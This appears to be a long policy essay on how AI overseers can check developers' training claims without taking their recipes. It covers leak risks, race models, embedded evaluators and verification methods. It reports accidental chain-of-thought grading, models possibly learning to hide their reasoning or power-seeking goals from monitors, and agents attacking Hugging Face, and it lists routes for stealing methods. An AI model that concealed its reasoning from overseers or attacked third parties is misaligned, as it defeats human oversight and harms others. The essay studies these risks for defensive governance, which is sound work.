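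A factor of two matters under Anthropic's safety policy, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. Cotra quotes two conditions for what the policy calls dramatically accelerated progress. Capability must be improving, or Anthropic must expect it to improve, twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the document it filed before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

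An overseer can largely check the first condition with test scores, as long as they cover unreleased models. Checking the second requires an explanation of the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its explanation. When a company sets its own safety threshold this way, judging whether it has crossed the threshold requires information about its research methods.

An earlier review shows how little an overseer can conclude from weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the sample and the framing of the questions, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The records METR saw in the autumn gave it much more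 evidence.

### Figures about methods, and the methods themselves

METR used some of Anthropic's most commercially sensitive information to explain and forecast the speed-up. But much of the information its summary lists is figures about methods, such as how pretraining efficiency had changed over time. An overseer could learn that a company's multiplier had grown from 3x to 9x in a year without learning which changes to the architecture or data had produced it. That might well be enough to estimate the current pace.

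Forecasting progress probably requires more than compute figures and test scores. If most of the gain came from one clever change, an overseer might expect progress to slow once the developer had made full use of it. If the gain came from hundreds of small improvements that AI agents now find routinely, the overseer should be more worried. To tell which happened, the overseer would need at least a rough description of where the gains came from, though it would still have little use for the training code. Such a description is close to the roadmap that McCandlish did not want rivals to have.

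METR's investigations of misbehaviour by AI systems have depended much less on such secrets. In its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions about any of the four companies. In the November assessment, most of the best evidence was redacted. The contrast isn't a clean test, because the two exercises had different terms and the November one covered a single company. But it fits the questions involved. A rival would learn almost nothing about efficiency from knowing whether a developer rewarded a model for tidy reasoning, but would want to know why that developer's models were improving twice as fast.

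## How much harm a leaked recipe would do

Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November report because rivals might use it. How much harm a leak would do depends on who reads it. The proliferation risk is that a group that has never built a frontier model gets working instructions. But even a hint that a method works, without the method itself, can speed up a race between leading developers.

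### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A thief who wants a frontier model's weights has to move an enormous file without anyone noticing. A 500-word description of a training method takes up about three kilobytes, and a researcher can memorise it. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods also exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines the problem of protecting these methods.

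One list gives 44 ways an outsider might get hold of a method, including hacking, bribing an employee, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher out in conversation. Experts judged some of these feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, such as using passwords left exposed or learning secrets from a former employee. The most valuable methods aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

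To protect its methods from the most capable states, a company might have to ban remote work on them, restrict its researchers' travel and house some of them on site. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify such burdensome measures. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *lock down the labs* claims that a spy could already learn these secrets at "any SF party". That is more rhetoric than evidence, but the essay also makes the good point that companies have to guard methods years before weights, because they are already developing the methods for models they haven't trained yet.

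A thief with enough chips can run stolen weights at once, but a stolen recipe is of little use without chips, data and engineers. A developer that has all three, though, can apply the recipe to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute, partly because of better methods. Even such efficient methods had not put frontier AI within reach of a small group. DeepSeek put the cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, but analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

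Methods for improving a model after pretraining are the main exception. A fine-tuning technique or a better way of prompting may cost little, so a small team could apply it to a model whose weights anyone can download. Leaking such a technique could add more to proliferation than leaking a pretraining method that only a handful of companies can afford to use.

### How much of a lead would leak

The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% under algorithmic security.

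The group says the harm from a leaked recipe depends on what kind of progress companies make. Architectural improvements become public when the code does, but a better dataset can be kept inside the data centre. Under filtered transparency, the group expects methods to leak mainly through what researchers remember. Its members say they are not security experts and invite people who are to make their own forecasts.

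To see what these percentages might mean, suppose a leader has found methods that together give a 10x compute multiplier. Improvements multiply together, so it is reasonable to apply the share that leaks to the multiplier's logarithm:

follower's multiplier = 10^(share leaked)

If the 10x came from ten equal improvements of about 1.26x each, a 47% leak would give the follower a little under five of them, or about 3x in total. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods and 10²⁵ with the leader's.

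| Arrangement | Share leaked | Follower's multiplier | Compute the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0% | 1x | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4x | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0x | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7x | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A company that could afford 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could build the model only under total transparency, and a group limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could not build it under any of these arrangements. On these figures, a leak mostly helps developers that were already fairly close to being able to build the model.

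The calculation probably overstates what a follower would gain, because some methods save compute only in very large runs and others need data the follower doesn't have. It also assumes the leader's improvements are about equal in size. If most of the 10x came from one idea, a follower would get nearly all the benefit or hardly any, depending on whether that idea leaked.

Lack of compute is also one reason the AI Futures Project worries less about covert projects than about bad regulation. In its scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the start of 2029, while AI research elsewhere uses about 100 million. With about 1/200 as much compute, the covert project would stay well behind the frontier even if it had every published method, but it might still build a model that could help someone make a virus.

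### How fast methods spread anyway

Some of these methods would reach rivals without a leak from an overseer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. By July 2025, basically all the other frontier companies had replicated the approach, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

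OpenAI had not published the recipe for o1, but anyone could see that the model spent time thinking and did better as a result. Rivals could therefore tell that the idea worked and find their own way of doing it. Rivals can also learn from a model's answers, and keeping the recipe from a regulator would not prevent that. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and train its own models on them.

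Methods also spread when researchers change employers, usually without anyone stealing documents. Some people do take documents, however. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres.

The ordinary rate of progress gives a rough idea of how much time a leak would save. The gap between the loosest and tightest arrangements in the table (4.7x and 1.4x) equals about 13 months of progress if methods improve 3x a year, or about eight months if they improve 6x a year.

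So a leak would probably give followers a capability months before they would have reached it themselves. Those months could still matter if governments and companies needed them to fix vulnerable software or stockpile protective equipment. Rivals copied o1 quickly, but most methods may be harder to copy, because many training tricks leave no visible sign in the finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years.

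### What a regulator's copy adds

Giving a regulator a copy of a recipe adds to the risk that the recipe will leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance in a given year that it leaks from the company and an independent 5% chance that it leaks from the regulator. The total risk is then 33.5%. If the company's own risk were only 2%, the regulator's copy would raise the total to about 7%, more than tripling it. A company with poor security therefore has a weak case for refusing a regulator on security grounds, while a company with excellent security has a better one, at least until the regulator's security is as good as its own.

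The number of people who already know the secret also matters. Telling ten officials about a method makes little difference if 1,000 employees use it, but triples the number of people who know it if only five researchers understand it. If officials read a company's files on its own premises, they wouldn't have a copy of the code to lose, but they could still remember an idea and take it to a later job in the industry.

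Hackers have stolen valuable information from regulators in other industries. In late 2020, they broke into the European Medicines Agency and obtained documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders used them to make more than $4 million. But drug regulators routinely receive confidential details of how companies make their products, and it is seldom reported when they keep those details safe. The thefts therefore show that the danger is real, but not how often an AI regulator would lose information.

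An AI regulator that held several companies' recipes in one place would be an unusually attractive target, because a single break-in could expose them all. It could reduce that risk by storing each company's material separately and giving different officials access to each. It could also collect less. An outline like the one Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires would do much less harm if stolen than the full training code.

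### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

A regulator that kept every method secret could still contribute to a race by publishing how capable each company's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a simple mathematical model.

Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. The variable *e* measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where a team would be just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

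Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower reasons like this:

1. To overtake the leader, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with a chance of about *s* − Δ of avoiding disaster.
2. If it holds back, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability *s*. That outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
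3. It will therefore hold back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. A leader with a big lead can be careful, while one with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Now let *e* be 1 and let each team's capability be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster would also be one half. Information makes the race more dangerous on average because teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety almost to nothing. That outweighs the extra care taken by a team that learns it is far ahead.

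The information in this model is about capability, not methods. Published test scores and compute figures can therefore intensify a race too, although people who want to keep recipes secret often consider them safe to disclose. A leaked method would do harm by changing the size of the lead. With *e* at 1, a leak that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

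Later models show that more information doesn't always make a race worse. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, public information is less risky in that model than each state knowing only its own capability, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Developers that had agreed to slow down might therefore need to see one another's test scores.

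Sharing methods can also sometimes help end a race. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. The follower can still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, and its new knowledge makes that threat more credible. Plan A's argument that publication removes the motive to race also relies on some agreement. A leak gives the follower the knowledge without one.

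These models don't predict how real companies will behave. They reduce safety to a single number and leave out regulators, public opinion and legal liability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about people. It reports a behavioural experiment in which participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards unsafe choices. Executives with shareholders and safety staff may react differently, but it would be unwise to assume that news of a rival's lead has no effect on them.

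A developer's rivals learn little from scores for a released model, because they can test the model themselves. The risk of intensifying a race comes mainly from scores for unreleased models and figures showing how fast a company is improving. An overseer can see these in confidence and publish its conclusions about the danger without ranking the companies. This might even slow a race. In RAND's own race model, developers have reasons to keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, which is different from common knowledge of who is winning.

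### Ranking the parts of a recipe

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. But he thought openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make competition tighter just as advanced AI arrived. A developer might then be unable to win the race if it used any safety method that slowed development or reduced performance.

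A training recipe contains several of these kinds of information. A statement about what the developer rewarded is mostly about the model's goals, while training scripts are source code, so Bostrom's analysis supports disclosing some parts of a recipe more readily than others. Secrecy also has a drawback. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

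People have long disagreed about whether an outline or the fine detail is more dangerous to leak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how American officials argued in the late 1940s about which atomic secrets mattered. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, emphasised the most advanced technical details. His opponents thought that knowing the general outline would save a rival a lot of time. For AI, the answer may depend on who receives the leak. The companies that copied o1 could do a lot with an outline, while a less skilled group would need details it could follow.

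The table ranks items roughly from least to most hazardous if each became public. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, based on how much a recipient could do with each item.

| Item | Proliferation hazard | Race hazard | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that no reward depended on the model's reasoning | Almost none | Almost none | Nothing that would make training cheaper |
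| Broad list of dangerous subjects filtered out of the data | Low | Almost none | Guess what the model hasn't learned |
| Training compute | Low | Moderate | Estimate how much a rival is spending |
| Test scores of unreleased models | Low | High | See who is ahead and by how much |
| Size of the compute multiplier | Low | High | Learn that large savings are possible, but not how to get them |
| Outline of the architecture and training stages | Moderate | High if it contains a surprise | Choose which ideas to try first |
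| Detailed data mixture | Moderate to high | High | Skip many expensive experiments |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and grading code | High | High | Train similar abilities into another model |
| Working training configuration, with code and settings | Very high | Very high | Repeat most of the process, given enough compute and data |

In a paper that Google supported, Hurel and colleagues rated similar risks of giving access to outside evaluators rather than regulators. They considered how much each kind of access would help someone learn to rebuild a model or make a similar one. They rated training data and methods as high risk, evaluation results as medium and information about computing infrastructure as low. That is close to the order in the table's proliferation column, except that they were more worried about evaluation results, which can show where a developer is heading.

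They also rated read access to a model's weights as carrying a high risk of model theft. An overseer that asks for weights to avoid asking about training may therefore be requesting the more dangerous item, because a thief would get a finished model from the weights but almost nothing from a statement about rewards.

Ranking details by how likely they are to leak gives a different order from ranking them by how much harm a leak would do. Somebody could remember a single trick after one meeting, but would probably need a copy of the files to reproduce a training configuration with tens of thousands of lines of code. A short description of an important new method may therefore need more protection than its length suggests, particularly if the method would also improve models that anyone can download.

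Leaking a training detail does less harm as other developers catch up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, would have been a valuable secret before researchers published it. A thief could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. Today, if a regulator's file explaining the basic technique leaked, no AI developer would learn anything new from it.

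## Ways to check claims about training without taking the recipe

An overseer who asks a developer for a few facts about training, rather than the whole recipe, needs a way to check them. The claim "no reward in training depended on the chain of thought" is a good test case for the available methods. It affects how far an overseer can trust a model's written reasoning, and a rival would learn almost nothing from it. Two leading companies have also trained models in ways that cast doubt on the claim, apparently by accident.

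Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally let some of the language models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning read the chain of thought. OpenAI found these graders by building a detection system and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing their reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

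The claim that no reward depended on a model's reasoning might be true even if a grader could see the reasoning, because the grader might have ignored it. OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without the reasoning and found no easily measured difference, but a difference too small to measure could still add up over a very long training run. It is better to ask for the claim that no grader could read the chain of thought, since an overseer can check it by looking at what the graders received.

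Finding a score that the reasoning changed can take far more work than finding an attempt that a faulty grader scored. If the grader scored 1.5% of attempts, an overseer who drew 200 at random from a complete log would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the reasoning changed the score in only one in 1,000 of the attempts that grader scored, the overseer would need to draw about 200,000 for the same chance of finding a changed score, and could recognise one only by regrading each attempt without the reasoning.

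| Method | What the overseer sees | How the claim could still be false | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The claim, and ideally how the developer checked it | The developer lied or overlooked a grader | Almost nothing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What individual employees know | Nobody noticed the fault, or those who did kept quiet | Anything staff mention beyond the question |
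| Reading code and logs on site | Grading code and a sample of graded attempts | The files are incomplete, or the run used different ones | Methods that the reader remembers |
| Embedded evaluators | Code, logs and staff, over weeks or months | The fault lies outside the agreed models or dates | More methods, and research plans |
| Queries on sealed data | A count of attempts in which the grader saw the reasoning | The query missed a format, or some records were absent | A little from each answer, more from many combined |
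| Proofs about training | Confirmation that a given record produced the model | The pressure on the reasoning came from something the proof doesn't cover | Very little from a mathematical proof, more from re-running parts of the training |

### Signed statements and what employees know

A penalty for lying would not have prevented either company's mistake if its staff believed that no grader could see the reasoning. Penalizing careless answers as well might have prevented it, because developers would then have a reason to scan their training runs before signing. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect information, whether intentionally or negligently. A developer's statement would therefore be most useful if it included how the developer had checked, how many attempts it had scanned and how often the scan had failed.

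Interviews can reveal differences between the official account and what the people who wrote the graders remember. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But interviews can't uncover a fault that nobody has noticed, and OpenAI seems to have found its faulty graders only when it built a tool to look for them.

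Employees also need to feel safe speaking. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but an engineer might reasonably doubt that it covers reporting a mislabelled grader. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and thinks this could discourage others from talking to evaluators. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who saw them may well answer evaluators' questions without volunteering anything more.

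### Reading code and logs on the developer's premises

An auditor checking the claim on site would read the code that assembles each grader's input, then sample graded attempts from the log and confirm that those inputs left out the reasoning. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a developer could otherwise select clean records. The auditor also needs evidence that the code they were shown is the code used in training. A frontier training run may use hundreds of task environments with different graders, and a fault in one of them is easy to miss.

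The post *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, from Apollo Research, suggests that a developer protect bulk material, such as training data or a large collection of raw reasoning, by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. The developer has to rely mainly on non-disclosure agreements to protect methods short enough to remember. An auditor checking the chain-of-thought claim needs to see some grading code, which may contain such methods, but doesn't need the settings that make the training efficient.

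RUSI's access–risk matrix is a more detailed planning tool. Hurel and colleagues set six types of access, including model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, meaning that someone learns enough to rebuild the model or make a similar one
- tampering with the model
- finding ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
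- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

For the chain-of-thought claim, the main risks are capability reconstruction and accidental exposure. Model theft is barely a risk because the auditor doesn't need the weights. The framework lists technical, procedural or contractual precautions for each risk, and whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take them. Its severity ratings, which came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, are only indicative.

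Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, escorts, on-site document rooms, and a ban on wireless connections for devices the company doesn't own. They admit that these take staff time and that a developer may lack people who know how to set them up.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents'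 analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. One reason to keep claims specific is that checking a single claim about graders would be much easier than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a White House document in which, as NPR reports, they undertook to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. All of this is voluntary. By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

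| Evaluator | Task | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, owned by Accenture, at Anthropic | Lead the first embedded evaluation | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still to settle when Anthropic announced it |
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, with six people | Much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Assess whether models could work covertly against their developers, with six people over four months | Selected code, data, checkpoints, and training attempts with their reasoning and rewards |
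| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, samples of attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |

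Apollo is best placed to check the chain-of-thought claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a TechCrunch report that Apollo will see reasoning traces together with rewards, where these are available. Apollo could look for rewards that fell when the reasoning looked bad, and read the grading code to see why. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so it could miss a faulty grader in another run. METR could do a similar check on the one run it is examining if the samples include what the graders saw.

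Most of these arrangements give assessors less access than an employee has. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Von Arx points out that none of the assessors at OpenAI can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where an engineer might have mentioned that a grader was receiving the wrong text. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

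The companies also keep some control over publication. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the fact independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to attest. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say which access it requested but didn't get, and it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

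Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September included time for the company to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a false claim about a model the public is already using.

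OpenAI announced its pilots only on 16 November. Transluce's pilot starts in early December, and Apollo has not said when its four-month pilot will begin. METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed came from a separate, earlier arrangement.

### Questions put to sealed data

An overseer could instead send a question to the training records and receive only the answer. For the chain-of-thought claim, it would work like this:

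1. The developer gathers the records of every graded attempt and gives the overseer a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short string computed from the files. If the developer later changed one record, the hash would no longer match.
2. The overseer writes a program that checks whether each grader's input contained any of the model's reasoning.
3. The developer inspects the program to make sure it can't copy out the records themselves.
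4. The program runs on the developer's machines, inside a sealed environment.
5. Only a count comes out, such as "0 of 40 million attempts".

The sealed environment could be a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, so the developer can't secretly substitute one that always returns zero.

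Apollo's post proposes a simpler version without special hardware, in which the evaluator sends grading prompts and the developer runs them on its training data and reports the scores. The post says evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good prompts, and suggests returning only the highest-scoring examples. But those examples could reveal secrets, since each might contain a valuable task. Counts can leak information too. An overseer who asked for the number of programming tasks, then the number in each language, then the number of each type, would gradually learn the data mixture, so the developer would need to limit the questions.

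OpenAI's search for faulty graders is the best evidence that such a query can work at frontier scale, because it covered real training runs and found a real problem. Anthropic's scan for tasks that rewarded power-seeking is another example. Each developer wrote and ran its own search, so neither search tested the sealed part. Charnock and colleagues think secure enclaves and similar tools must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time.

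The hash proves only that the records haven't changed since the developer made it. The developer could have left out embarrassing attempts beforehand. To rule that out, an overseer needs evidence that the records are the ones that produced the model.

### Proofs that a model came from a given training record

The most direct evidence comes from repeating parts of the training. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the overseer a hash of each one, along with hashes of the data, code and random numbers used in between. After the run, the overseer picks some intervals at random. A trusted party repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If it does, the record for that interval is genuine.

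Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals of equal length and the developer has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 20 intervals would miss the fraud 36% of the time, while repeating 60 would miss it about 5% of the time. Repeating 60 would add 6% to the compute bill, or $6 million for a $100 million run.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described a method of this kind in 2023 and tested it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They added a check that needs less computation. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, so an overseer can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data it was supposedly trained on, without repeating the training. Reinforcement learning on a frontier model would be harder to repeat, because the model generates its own attempts during training, thousands of chips work at slightly different speeds, and tiny rounding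 differences can make two runs diverge. Whoever repeats an interval also has to handle the data and code, so that work would need to happen on site or in an enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the record or the numbers that went into it. The developer commits to its data and starting weights by handing over something like a hash. It then writes each training step as equations and computes a short proof that hidden numbers matching the commitments satisfy all of them. The overseer can check the proof quickly and confirm that the committed data and method produced the committed model.

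Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented a system called Kaizen and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, and the overseer could check the result in about an eighth of a second. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one step would take nearly three years on the same equipment, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

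Hardware could provide similar evidence at far lower cost. Some recent AI chips can already sign a statement of what software they are running. If every chip in a run signed the code it loaded, the data it received and the checkpoint it produced, the signatures would form a chain from the first step to the finished model. The overseer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had extracted a signing key. The developer would have to set the system up before training began, so it wouldn't work for models that had already been trained. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated such a chain for a complete frontier run.

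Even a perfect chain would show only where the model came from. Someone would still have to query the record or read the grading code to learn whether a grader saw the reasoning.

### True claims that mislead

A developer could pass every one of these checks and still have taught its model to hide what it is thinking. In the scenario Apollo's post describes, staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning during training, go back to an earlier checkpoint, add examples with nicer-looking reasoning, and continue. The model learns to imitate the examples, even though no reward ever depends on the chain of thought. After enough rounds, the effect is hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning.

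Redwood mentions two other ways training could affect a model's reasoning. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit habits of concealment from one trained with a faulty grader. Rewards for tidy final answers can also make the reasoning tidier. Redwood thinks either could plausibly matter more than the small share of attempts that OpenAI's faulty grader scored. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one claim.

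Apollo proposes that developers log each intervention during training, including what they saw and how they responded, and share the log with a reviewer after any redactions. The log would reveal much less than the training data would. For an overseer worried about hidden reasoning, it might be more informative than a proof about rewards, because it would show whether the developer kept responding to bad reasoning by training on better-looking reasoning. But the developer writes the log and has a reason to play down how often that happened, so interviews and checkpoints would still be useful for checking it. Nobody yet knows how much of this kind of intervention is too much.

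### What an audit can conclude, and who can check it

The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* limit an auditor's conclusions to what its access can support. For the chain-of-thought claim, the first of the four levels would let an auditor report that the developer says no grader saw the reasoning and that nothing contradicts this. At the second, the auditor could add that a sample of logs is consistent with the claim. At the third, with all the training data and white-box access, it could report having looked for faulty graders throughout the run. The fourth is meant to hold even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, which would probably require something like the hardware chain. Most published assurance about training is still at or near the first level.

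Stronger checks depend on people as well as technology. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six embedded researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Evaluators need access to frontier training to learn how to inspect it, but developers hesitate to give access to people without that experience. Apollo's post suggests practising on old training runs, whose secrets matter less. Reuters says the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also worsen the shortage of evaluators and prevent the few available experts from comparing developers.

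The developer also chooses which evaluators get access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and rules on each request for further access.

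The public sees even less than the evaluators do. Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. It still estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning things such as power-seeking goals. To refine that estimate, Redwood needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, because 1.5% of an enormous run could be more training than nearly any published experiment on this question has used. OpenAI left that figure out because it is commercially sensitive, but added answers to Redwood's other most important questions after seeing a draft of the review.

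Redwood says the published case looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the missing information is favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspects OpenAI of choosing what to reveal. An outside reviewer could have seen the reinforcement learning figure in confidence and told readers whether it changed the conclusion, though suspicious readers would then have had to trust the reviewer.
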